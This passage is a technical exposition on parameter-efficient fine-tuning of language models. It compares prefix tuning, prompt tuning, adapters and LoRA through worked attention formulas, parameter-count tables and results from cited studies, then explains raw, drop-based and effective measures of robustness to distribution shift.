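On E2E, a dataset that pairs tables of restaurant data with descriptions, prefix tuning of a medium-sized GPT-2 scored 69.7 BLEU, while full fine-tuning scored 68.2. Adapters with the same number of tuned parameters scored 66.3, and adapters with 30 times as many scored 68.9. On summarisation with BART, prefix tuning got a ROUGE-2 score of 20.93, against 22.27 for full fine-tuning. Li and Liang suggest that the size of the summarisation dataset, its longer inputs or the difficulty of the task could explain this result. With 50 to 500 training examples, prefix tuning did better than full fine-tuning on both tasks, but its lead shrank as the number of examples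 grew.

### Training only the input layer

Li and Liang also tested a version that trained vectors only at the input layer, which is essentially prompt tuning. With ten vectors, it scored 62.2 BLEU on E2E, compared with 69.7 for the full prefix. It scored 48.1 with one vector and 61.9 with twenty, so more vectors would probably not have closed the gap. They concluded that input-layer vectors alone don't give enough control over the model.

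This seems to conflict with the success of prompt tuning on T5. Model size probably explains much of the difference, because this GPT-2 has only 345 million weights and prompt tuning also struggled on small T5 models. The tasks differ as well, since describing a restaurant takes a full sentence and most SuperGLUE answers are only a word or two.

Other changes to the prefix had smaller effects. Placing ten trained vectors between the table and the description, instead of before both, lowered the score to 67.2. Vectors there can affect how the model writes the description but not how it processes the table. Lengthening the prefix helped up to about 10 vectors for tables and 200 for summaries. Beyond that, the training loss kept falling while test scores got slightly worse, a sign that even a small add-on to a frozen model can overfit.

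How the prefix was initialized mattered most when data was scarce. Random numbers gave low and erratic scores, and Li and Liang got much better results by starting from the keys and values that the model computes for real words. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than unrelated ones such as "elephant", but both worked better than random numbers.

### Attention with a prefix

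The effect of a prefix on one layer has a simple form. Transformers run several attention computations side by side, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Take one head and one token with query $q$. Let $k_j$ be the keys of the input tokens and $o$ the head's output without a prefix. Now add a prefix with keys $p_i$, and collect its keys in the matrix $P_K$ and its values in $P_V$. He and colleagues show that the new output is

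$$o'=(1-\lambda)\,o+\lambda\,\text{Attention}(q,P_K,P_V)$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the attention that goes to the prefix:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot p_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot p_i/\sqrt{d_k})+\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

For example, suppose two input tokens have exponentiated match scores of 3 and 1, and values $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$. Without a prefix, their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is $(3,1)$. Adding one prefix vector with an exponentiated score of 4 and the value $(1,5)$ raises the total score to 8. Then $\lambda=4/8=0.5$, and the output becomes $0.5\,(3,1)+0.5\,(1,5)=(2,3)$.

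An exponential is never zero, so $\lambda$ is always positive. Unlike a LoRA update that starts at zero, a newly added prefix therefore generally changes the model's output before any training. This may be partly why starting values matter so much. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) classify both prompt tuning and prefix tuning as methods that don't start at the pretrained model. They also find that a prefix, like an adapter, generally can't be merged into its layer's weights. Keeping it separate slowed generation only slightly in one test on a 72-billion-weight Qwen model, where a prefix raised the time to generate an answer from 69.3 to 70.9 seconds.

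### A prefix as a kind of adapter

He and colleagues used this formula to connect prefix tuning with adapters. Written with $q$ as a column, the prefix's contribution and an adapter's correction are

$$P_V^T\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{P_K\,q}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{\text{up}}\,f(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

Prefix tuning and adapters both multiply a vector by one matrix, apply a nonlinearity and multiply by a second matrix. The prefix keys correspond to $W_{\text{down}}$ and the prefix values to $W_{\text{up}}$. The number of prefix vectors therefore limits the correction just as an adapter's width does.

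Unlike an adapter, a prefix scales down the existing output when it adds its correction. It computes that correction from the input to the attention step, while an adapter normally uses the step's result. Developers can also put an adapter after the feed-forward block, where a prefix can't go. Finally, a prefix makes a separate correction in every attention head. Because each head handles only a short slice of the vector, a few prefix vectors can cover more of the possible directions in that slice.

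He et al. tested the last two differences on English-to-Romanian translation. Cutting the prefix from 200 vectors to 30 lowered the score only from 35.6 to 35.2 BLEU. The same cut to an adapter running alongside attention lowered it from 35.6 to 33.7. When they gave each attention head its own adapter of width 30, the score was 35.3, so acting on each head separately seems to account for the prefix's advantage at small sizes.

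With larger budgets, methods that modify the feed-forward block did better. An adapter of width 200 placed there scored 36.4, although it trained fewer parameters than the 200-vector prefix. Lengthening the prefix eventually stopped helping. He and colleagues then combined a 30-vector prefix with a wide adapter on the feed-forward block and reached 37.5, about the same as full fine-tuning (37.3). As with LoRA, methods do worse when they leave out the feed-forward block.

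### What a prefix cannot change

In the worked example, adding the prefix lowered the attention weights on the two input tokens from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.375 and 0.125. The first token still gets three times as much attention as the second. This holds for any prefix. If $a_j$ is the weight on input token $j$ before adding the prefix, the weight afterwards is

$$a_j'=(1-\lambda)\,a_j$$

Petrov and colleagues argue that this is a serious limit. Within a layer, a prefix can't change which input tokens a head focuses on. It can only add to the head's output, and if the prefix has one vector, the addition always points in the same direction. Full fine-tuning can change the queries and keys, and so can LoRA if it updates the matrices that produce them.

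They tested the argument on a transformer with one layer and one head, trained to sort ten digits in ascending order. It sorted 91% of sequences entirely correctly. After full fine-tuning, it could sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix tuning with one vector scored 0%. The pretrained head attends to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it attend to the largest first.

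Prefix tuning succeeded when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model performed one at random. Training a prefix for each task raised accuracy from about 25% to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer model with the same training, a prefix reached 93% on a new task that combined sorting in ascending order with adding one. But a prefix reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

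In a four-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA update to the feed-forward blocks learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%. A shortage of trainable parameters therefore doesn't explain the prefix's failure. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) also found soft prompts less flexible than methods that train the weights, using models that predict coin flips. The models were pretrained on coins with every possible bias. Soft prompts improved their predictions for new sets of coins, but could not fully adapt them to a set containing only two kinds of coin.

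If prefixes mostly bring out existing skills, they are less likely to overwrite general knowledge. That would fit the better results that both 2021 papers reported on some unfamiliar data. However, a prefix could still bring out a shortcut.

### Beyond a single layer

The limit is weaker in deep models because one layer's output becomes the next layer's input. *ReasonCACHE* (2026), which uses prefix tuning to teach reasoning to frozen models, describes how the prefix alters the tokens' vectors in the early layers, and how deeper layers compute their queries, keys and values from these altered vectors.

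Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's output for token $i$ without a prefix, $\mu$ the value of a single prefix vector and $\lambda_i$ the attention that token $i$ gives it. With the prefix, the output is $\lambda_i\mu+(1-\lambda_i)t_i$. The second layer scores the match between tokens $i$ and $j$ with a fixed matrix $H$. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

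$$\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^TH\mu+(1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\,t_i^TH\mu+\lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^THt_j+(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^THt_j$$

Without a prefix, the score would be $t_i^THt_j$. The third term contains $t_j$, so one layer later the prefix can raise the attention on some tokens relative to others. But unlike full fine-tuning, it can't change $H$, which determines how the contents of two tokens interact.

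It is still unknown how far this limit applies to large language models. Petrov and colleagues say they mostly studied toy problems. Large models also learn so many skills in pretraining that a useful task may rarely need a completely new one.

### Why prefix tuning fell behind

Developers now use LoRA far more than prefix tuning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, offer a different explanation. They found that prefix tuning visibly changed the attention among the real tokens in the last layer of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model but still performed badly. They argue that an inability to change attention patterns therefore can't be the main problem in deep models. They show these patterns for only two example texts, but the result is what we would expect from the two-layer calculation.

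They blame $\lambda$ instead. The prefix and the input share a fixed total of attention, so giving more to one leaves less for the other. If every match score were equal, 32 prefix vectors would get half the attention with a 32-token input but only 1% with a 3,168-token input. A long prefix can therefore overwhelm a short question, yet have little effect during a long chain of reasoning. Training can partly compensate by raising the prefix keys' scores, but no single setting will suit inputs of every length.

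Wang and colleagues also measured how similar a Qwen model's internal vectors remained to those of the original, on a scale where 1 means no change. LoRA scored 0.998. Prefix tuning scored 0.880 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.824 with 32 and 0.796 with 64. Prefix tuning therefore changed the model's internal representations more than LoRA did, even though it left every weight frozen and LoRA modified them.

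Their remedy takes the prefix out of the competition. They replace the prefix's contribution with a trainable matrix $M$ and add it to the ordinary attention output:

$$o'=o+M^T\phi(q)$$

The function $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinearity applied to each element of the query separately. The original output is not scaled down, and the size of the addition no longer depends on input length. The result looks a lot like the adapters that He and colleagues attached to individual heads, so the fix works partly by making prefix tuning less like a prompt.

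Wang and colleagues trained two models on three classification tasks with one example per class. Their method averaged 8.1 percentage points more than LoRA and 29.4 more than prefix tuning. On a date-understanding task with Llama 2, it scored 71.2%, compared with 67.4% for LoRA, 38.8% for full fine-tuning and 21.3% for prefix tuning. They list a single learning rate, 0.00002, in their training details. LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, and Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for prompt tuning, so some of these gaps may be due to poorly chosen learning rates for the other methods.

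They also tested the adapted models, without further training, on sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories. At various points during training, their method usually gave one of the best trade-offs between accuracy on the training task and accuracy on the bank queries. Because this is a different task with different labels, it measures how much general ability a model keeps more than its robustness to a shift within one task.

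Prefix tuning still does well in some recent work. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a simplified prefix to replace a long document and reports that it beat a LoRA update of the same memory size by 4.5 points on a translation benchmark. On GPT-2, training vectors at every layer beat training them only at the input, but *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) found that prefix tuning did worse overall than soft prompts at the input layer, despite using more parameters.

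## How many parameters each method tunes

A method's tuned-parameter budget is the number of parameters it trains for a task, often given as a percentage of the model's total. The budget depends on the model's shape and on settings such as adapter width or LoRA rank, so it can vary widely within one method. An adapter of width 256 has about 30 times as many parameters as one of width 8.

### Counting for one model

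Take a model the size of the larger BERT, with $L=24$ layers, vectors of $d=1{,}024$ numbers and about 340 million parameters.

An adapter of width $m$ has two matrices with $dm$ entries each, plus $d+m$ trainable constants. Two adapters of width 64 in every layer come to

$$2L(2dm+d+m)=48\times132{,}160=6{,}343{,}680$$

A LoRA update of rank $r$ to a $d\times k$ matrix has $r(d+k)$ parameters. The query and value matrices in this model are square, so rank 8 on both of them in every layer gives

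$$2L\times2dr=48\times16{,}384=786{,}432$$

Prefix tuning trains a key and a value of $d$ numbers each, at every layer, for each of its $p$ positions. A 10-vector prefix therefore has

$$p\times L\times2d=10\times24\times2{,}048=491{,}520$$

Prompt tuning trains only $pd$ numbers, which is 102,400 for a 100-vector prompt.

| Method | Setting | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 340,000,000 | 100% |
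| Adapters | two per layer, width 64 | 6,343,680 | 1.87% |
| LoRA | query and value matrices, rank 8 | 786,432 | 0.23% |
| Prefix tuning | 10 vectors | 491,520 | 0.14% |
| Prompt tuning | 100 vectors | 102,400 | 0.03% |

These counts leave out some small sets of parameters. The original adapter recipe also trains the layer-normalisation parameters, which add 98,304 here, nearly as many as in the 100-vector prompt. A new output layer would add a few thousand more for a typical classification task.

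The order in the table reflects common settings, and other settings could easily change it. A rank-64 LoRA update to the same matrices and a 128-vector prefix would each have 6,291,456 parameters, within 1% of the adapters' count. Extending rank-8 LoRA to all the attention and feed-forward matrices, which is closer to current practice, would raise its count to 3,538,944, or 1.04% of the model.

### Larger models, smaller shares

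The same settings produce a smaller percentage in a larger model. In a standard transformer layer, the attention matrices have $4d^2$ weights and the feed-forward block has $8d^2$, so the layers together have about $12Ld^2$. That is 302 million in the example, and most of the rest are vocabulary vectors. Dividing each budget by $12Ld^2$, and ignoring the constants in the adapters, gives these approximate shares:

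$$\text{adapters: }\frac{m}{3d}\qquad\text{LoRA: }\frac{r}{3d}\qquad\text{prefix: }\frac{p}{6d}\qquad\text{prompt: }\frac{p}{12Ld}$$

Doubling the width $d$ halves all four shares. The share of a soft prompt at the input layer also falls as the model gets deeper, because extra layers add parameters to the model but not to the prompt.

Lester and colleagues report that a five-vector prompt for the largest T5, which has 11 billion weights, has 20,480 parameters. Their default of 100 vectors therefore has 409,600. This is four times as many as the 100-vector prompt in the example, but only 0.004% of the model instead of 0.03%, so comparing percentages across models of different sizes can be misleading.

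### Trained parameters and stored parameters

A method may train more parameters than it keeps. Li and Liang report that the prefixes they kept after training for a medium-sized GPT-2 had 250,000 parameters on two table-to-text datasets and 500,000 on a third. This GPT-2 has the same depth and width as the example model, so the formula implies prefixes of about five and ten vectors.

The auxiliary network they discarded after training was far larger than the prefix. For each position, it had to turn 512 numbers into 49,152. A single matrix that did this would have 25.2 million entries, about 51 times as many as the 10-vector prefix and four times as many as the adapters in the table. The 0.1% that papers report for prefix tuning normally includes only the parameters that remain after training. Lester and colleagues report the two counts separately, with prefix tuning needing 0.1% to 1% of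 the model's parameters to run and more to train.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Over-Parameterization for Generalizable Low-Rank Adaptation*, deliberately train more parameters than the finished LoRA matrices contain. They split some of the matrices into chains of arrays, train the arrays, and multiply them back together at the end. For example, an $8\times1{,}024$ matrix has 8,192 entries. Splitting it into two arrays with 4,096 and 8,192 entries raises the number of trained parameters to 12,288, but the product is still an $8\times1{,}024$ matrix. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they report gains over ordinary LoRA of 12.13% with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 6.17% with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The finished update can't represent anything that ordinary LoRA couldn't, so any benefit from the extra parameters must come from how training proceeds.

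Merging a LoRA update increases the storage it needs. A developer who merges the update into the model and saves the result has trained 786,432 parameters but stores another 340 million.

### What the budget doesn't measure

The number of parameters a method trains is a poor guide to its memory use. With four-byte numbers and the Adam optimizer, a trained parameter takes 16 bytes, four each for its value, its gradient and the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes four. On this count, full fine-tuning of the example model takes 5.44 gigabytes, while training the adapters takes 1.46 and training the soft prompt takes 1.36, including the frozen model. The adapters have 62 times as many parameters as the prompt, but training them takes only 7% more memory. All the methods also need memory for intermediate results, which depends more on the length and number of the inputs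 than on how many parameters are trained.

The saving in computation is smaller still. Thinking Machines Lab counts the multiplications for an $N\times N$ weight matrix. Full fine-tuning needs $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to send the error signal back to the previous layer, and $N^2$ to find the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA avoids only the last of these, and its two thin matrices add $6Nr$. Its cost relative to full fine-tuning is

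$$\frac{2N^2+6Nr}{3N^2}=\frac23+\frac{2r}{N}$$

For an $N \times N$ weight matrix with $N=1{,}024$ and $r=8$, LoRA trains 1.6% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but requires 68% as much computation. Training a soft prompt also requires a backward pass through the model.

A method that tunes fewer parameters can require more computation when the finished model runs. A merged LoRA update adds no computation. A 100-vector prompt tunes the fewest parameters in the table, but it lengthens a 128-token input by 78%, and in a model like BERT every layer must process the additional positions for each new input. A 10-vector prefix adds far less computation, and Li and Liang found that even prefixes longer than this had a negligible effect on speed.

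The number of tuned parameters also doesn't measure how far training moves the model from its starting point. Tuning few parameters restricts the kinds of change that training can make, but not their size. For example, multiplying every entry of LoRA's matrix $B$ by ten makes the change to the weights ten times as large, with the same number of parameters. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, but with a low learning rate and few steps it may change them all very little. The size of the change matters for robustness because the argument for freezing weights is that it preserves what the model learned in pretraining.

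### Comparisons at matched and varied budgets

Li and Liang compared prefix tuning with adapters on three table-to-text datasets, with each method tuning 0.1% as many parameters as GPT-2 has. Prefix tuning led by 3.4 BLEU on restaurant descriptions, 4.9 on WebNLG (facts about places, people and other entities) and 4.0 on DART, which includes tables from Wikipedia on many subjects, for an average lead of 4.1. Half of the WebNLG test set covers topics absent from training, so its score combines in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. On the WebNLG topics that appeared in training, the lead was 8.4.

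The 0.1% limit restricts adapters severely: with two per layer, their width would be only about three. When Li and Liang allowed adapters 3% of the model's parameters, prefix tuning's average lead over them fell to 0.7 BLEU. This is good evidence that prefixes make better use of a very small parameter budget, but not that they are better in general. On translation with larger budgets, He and colleagues found that adapters on the feed-forward block did better than a long prefix.

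Tuning more parameters can also give worse results. Li and Liang fine-tuned only the top two layers of GPT-2, about 25 million weights or 7% of the model. This scored 41.0 on DART, while tuning a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model scored 46.4 and full fine-tuning scored 46.2. Training only the top layers cannot change how the lower layers process the table.

Tuning more parameters within one method often brings modest gains. On news summarisation with BART, a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model scored 20.03 on ROUGE-2, and one with 2% scored 20.93. The increase closed about 40% of the gap between the smaller prefix and full fine-tuning.

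Ding, Qin and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large-scale pre-trained language models* (2023), covering more than 100 language tasks. Full fine-tuning did best on average, with LoRA and adapters fairly close behind. Prefix tuning trailed both, although it trained more parameters.

Studies that compare a small add-on, such as an adapter or soft prompt, with full fine-tuning usually vary both the number of tuned parameters and the way the model is modified. If the add-on does better on out-of-distribution data, the smaller number of parameters may not be the reason. A better test of parameter count is to vary it within one method, by changing the rank of a low-rank update, the width of an adapter or the length of a soft prompt, although each setting may need a different learning rate.

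### When LoRA runs out of capacity

Thinking Machines Lab offers a rough way to estimate when a dataset is large enough to exhaust a LoRA update's capacity. Earlier work on synthetic data found that neural networks can store about two bits of information per parameter. A language model's loss on ordinary text is around one bit per token, so the number of tokens in a dataset gives an approximate upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it.

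By this estimate, the rank-8 update in the example could hold about 1.6 million bits, enough to memorise about 1.6 million tokens. But a model doesn't need to memorise its training data to do well on new examples, and Thinking Machines Lab warns that the calculation overstates the capacity required. It is still an open question how much capacity useful learning needs.

In the lab's experiments, the loss kept falling even when training exceeded a LoRA update's capacity, but more slowly than in full fine-tuning. The lab measured loss rather than the quality of generated answers, so these results don't directly show how the models would perform as assistants. They also don't measure robustness to distribution shift.

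Some of LoRA's disadvantages have nothing to do with capacity. On a 10,000-example reasoning dataset, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size (the number of examples used for each update) grew, and a higher rank didn't help. The lab suspects that a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the problem matters less in practice.

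Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. Here the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, each attempt provides at most about one bit of information, however long it is. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most about 320,000 bits in total. Even at rank 1, LoRA has about 3 million parameters in this model, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning, as expected from this calculation.

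### Which parameters to train

In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning works equally well with any few thousand parameters. They froze LoRA's matrix $A$ and trained only a fixed number of entries in the $B$ matrices, chosen from across the whole model. In one condition they picked the entries at random. In the other they ran a few examples through the model before training it, calculated the gradient for each entry, and kept the entries with the largest average gradients. An entry's average gradient tends to be large if most examples push it in the same direction.

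In supervised training, where the model learns from example answers, the choice of entries hardly mattered. After training on general instructions, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 71.1% on seven benchmarks with 100,000 random entries, 71.4% with selected ones and 71.5% with all of LoRA. Before this training, it already scored 70.9%, which left little room for differences. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model improved more, from 53.0% to 61.6% with random entries, 61.9% with selected ones and 62.4% with full LoRA.

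Reinforcement learning produced a very different result on models that had not been trained to follow instructions:

| Model and test | Untrained | Random entries | Selected entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 17.4% | 18.8% | 43.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 74.8% | 74.6% |

Training updated only 10,000 entries in the smaller model and 50,000 in the larger one. Each comparison used the same number of random and selected entries, so the number of parameters can't explain the gap.

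Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to how gradients change between steps. In supervised training of the 7-billion-parameter model, gradients at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. In reinforcement learning the average was −0.03, so their directions were almost unrelated. A hundred equal steps in one direction move a parameter 100 step lengths, while a hundred in random directions typically move it about 10. Most parameters therefore end up close to where they started, and a random sample is likely to miss the few that receive a consistent signal.

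These runs also show that the size of a change is only loosely related to its effect. The random entries moved by roughly as much in total as the selected ones, but training them barely changed the model's predictions.

The result depends on the starting model. Tuning random entries raised an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 43.6% to 50.2% on MATH-500, close to the 50.8% it reached with either selected entries or full LoRA.

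Sehanobish and Lovering also tested whether selected entries carry over to other data. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on the MATH problems, this time ranking entries by the average squared gradient. It scored 74.4% on GSM8K with 50,000 selected entries and 73.8% with full LoRA. On a set of 40 competition problems, the scores were 35.0% and 32.5%, a difference of one problem. The selected entries didn't do worse than full LoRA on these tests, but the evidence that they generalise better is weak.

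### One vector per layer

An even smaller add-on can match LoRA on many tasks. For an input vector $z$, a LoRA update $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta Wz$ to the output of a weight matrix. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, split this addition into two parts. If $\mu$ is the average input vector, then

$$\Delta Wz=\Delta W\mu+\Delta W(z-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input, and the second varies. For example, let

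$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4\\-0.2&-0.4\end{pmatrix},\quad \mu=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad z=\begin{pmatrix}4\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The update adds $(1.2,-1.2)$ to the output for this $z$. Of that, $(1,-1)$ is the constant part and $(0.2,-0.2)$ is specific to the input.

Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA updates on 17 reasoning, knowledge and classification tasks with 18 language models. Keeping only the constant part of the update preserved 85% of LoRA's improvement on average. Removing the constant part still preserved 61%, so it and the rest of the update overlap in what they can do.

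They then trained the constant directly, as one vector per layer that the model adds at every position of every input. This "shift adapter" (not an adapter in the bottleneck sense) needs only $Ld$ parameters, or 24,576 in the example model. Its average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% for the unadapted models. On a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed average accuracy by only 0.3 points, so these tasks evidently didn't need many parameters.

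Full fine-tuning averaged 71.8% in the same experiments. It can make every weight change that LoRA can, so its lower score is probably due to overfitting or the training settings rather than a lack of capacity.

A constant vector can't supply an ability that the frozen model lacks. Gröger and colleagues tested this on copies of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved early in pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, rank-8 LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a constant vector could do so for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods were about equal. Arbitrary rules, such as a made-up letter cipher, were also harder to reduce to a constant. The constant part of LoRA preserved 74% of the improvement on these rules, the lowest figure for any type of task.

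## How robustness to shift is measured

Researchers use three main measures of robustness to distribution shift. These can rank the same models differently, so a claim that adapters are "more robust" than full fine-tuning means little unless we know which measure was used.

### Raw scores and drops

The simplest measure is the raw OOD score, $\text{OOD}(f)$, which is the accuracy or F1 of a model $f$ on shifted data. Someone choosing a model for unfamiliar inputs will care about this number most. But a high OOD score may just mean the model is better at the task in general.

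The second measure is the drop from ID to OOD data:

$$\text{drop}(f)=\text{ID}(f)-\text{OOD}(f)$$

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the original test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted set, but it drops 14 points while the first drops 5, so they would call the first more robust.

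The drop can also be misleading. A model that guesses at random does equally badly on both test sets, so its drop is about zero. A model that has learned only part of the task may also have a small drop, because its score on the in-distribution test set is already low.

### Effective robustness

The third measure compares a model's OOD score with the score that ordinary models tend to get when they do equally well on ID data. Let $\beta(x)$ be the typical OOD score of ordinary models whose ID score is $x$. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

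$$\rho(f)=\text{OOD}(f)-\beta(\text{ID}(f))$$

To find $\beta$, they fitted a line to 78 image classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet training images, with no special robustness technique. They left out the other models in their collection of 204 because they wanted to compare those with the baseline.

They fitted the line on a logit scale. The logit of a score $p$, written as a fraction, is

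$$\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a right answer. A model with 90% accuracy gets nine answers right for each one it gets wrong, so its odds are 9 and its logit is 2.20. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit. Raising it from 89% to 99% is also a gain of ten points, but it eliminates ten of every eleven errors and adds 2.50 to the logit.

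The trend is then

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x))=a+b\,\text{logit}(x)$$

where the fit determines $a$ and $b$. A straight line through the raw percentages could predict scores above 100%, which can't happen here. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used a similar transformation called the probit, which is based on the normal distribution. They found that either scale made the linear trends much more precise.

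### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose the trend for fully fine-tuned models has $a=0$ and $b=0.5$. An ID score of 90% has a logit of 2.20. Half of that is 1.10, which converts back to a predicted OOD score of 75%.

| Invented model | ID | OOD | Drop | OOD predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 90% | 75% | 15 | 75.0% | 0.0 |
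| Adapter | 80% | 72% | 8 | 66.7% | +5.3 |
| Soft prompt | 64% | 57% | 7 | 57.1% | −0.1 |

Full fine-tuning beats the adapter on raw OOD score, but the adapter has the smaller drop and the higher effective robustness.

The soft prompt has the smallest drop, but only because it learned the task less well. Based on the trend, a fully fine-tuned model with an ID score of 64% would also score about 57% on the OOD data. A developer could probably get the same small drop by stopping full fine-tuning early.

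High effective robustness doesn't necessarily make a method useful either. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is the change a technique makes to a model's raw OOD score. Switching from full fine-tuning to the adapter in this example gives a relative robustness of $72-75=-3$ points. Taori and colleagues found a real case of high effective but negative relative robustness among image models trained to resist adversarial edits. On a test that uses the worst prediction among similar video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but for one common network design, the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. They argue that a useful technique should improve both measures.

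### When the trend is a good baseline

Effective robustness makes sense only if ID scores predict OOD scores well among ordinary models. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 image models. For 1,060 models trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer version, the line relating ID to OOD scores explained 99.7% of the variation in transformed OOD scores. Changing the models' settings, training them for longer or giving them more data of the same kind moved them along the line but not off it. This is good evidence that an undertrained model can have a small drop from ID to OOD scores without being unusually robust.

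The trend did not hold for detecting tumours in images of tissue from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove this variation. On a shift like this, a model's distance from a fitted line is a poor measure of its robustness.

Effective robustness also depends on which models define the baseline. In their survey of question-answering models, Awadalla and colleagues fitted the trend to fully fine-tuned models. These models therefore have an effective robustness of about zero on average, and the value for an adapter or LoRA model measures how far it departs from that trend.

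Robustness is also harder to compare when models were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a large collection of photographs. Which group appeared more robust depended on whether the ID test set came from ImageNet or YFCC. The paper therefore uses both ID scores together when comparing OOD scores. An adapter and a fully fine-tuned model avoid this problem if they share a pretrained model and were trained on the same questions. It is more of a concern for zero-shot models, which have no task training data for an ID test set to match.

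### Comparing models with equal ID scores

Researchers can also control for ID performance without fitting one trend to a large collection of models. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compare two methods at the same ID score and call the one with the higher OOD score more robust.

It is hard to train two methods to exactly the same ID score, so Liu and colleagues trained each model on samples of different sizes from the same dataset. They chose training settings separately for every model and sample size, measured ID and OOD performance, and interpolated between the results to get a curve for each model of estimated OOD scores over a range of ID scores.

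Suppose, as an invented example, that full fine-tuning scores 70% on ID data and 56% on OOD data with 1,000 training examples, and 80% and 64% with 10,000. Linear interpolation gives an estimated OOD score of 60% for full fine-tuning at an ID score of 75%. An adapter that scores 75% on ID data and 63% on OOD data is 3 points more robust by this comparison.

The same runs also show how many training examples each method needs to reach a given ID score, which is called its sample efficiency. Liu and colleagues found that better sample efficiency only sometimes goes with better robustness. They left adapters and other PEFT methods to future work, but the technique applies to them unchanged.

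Comparing methods at equal in-distribution (ID) scores has two practical limits. The methods' scores must overlap, so if full fine-tuning reaches 95% and a soft prompt never exceeds 80%, the two can't be compared at full fine-tuning's best score. Training on small samples can also be unstable. Liu and colleagues suspect that this lowered the larger BERT's robustness in one of their comparisons, where some of its runs used fewer than 1,000 examples.

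### What averages can hide

Studies often average OOD scores over several test sets. This makes the result less dependent on any one dataset, but a method that gains 8 points on medical questions and loses 6 on film plots then averages a gain of 1 point across the two. A hospital choosing a method would probably want to see the medical score separately.

The average also depends on which test sets researchers include. Awadalla and colleagues averaged over 15 test sets, with between 674 and 16,980 questions each. If every set counts equally, a question from the smallest has about 25 times the weight of one from the largest.

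Even a single test set can mix groups of examples on which models behave differently. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets for examples that break the usual trend and found subsets, some containing more than half of the test set, on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that, in this research, some of the models that were best at diagnosing chest X-rays from one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there was high.

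Because the search targeted examples that break the trend, we can't use the size of these subsets to estimate how often a group chosen in advance would show the same reversal. But the result means that a good fit to the average is weak evidence that models aren't relying on shortcuts.

### Random seeds

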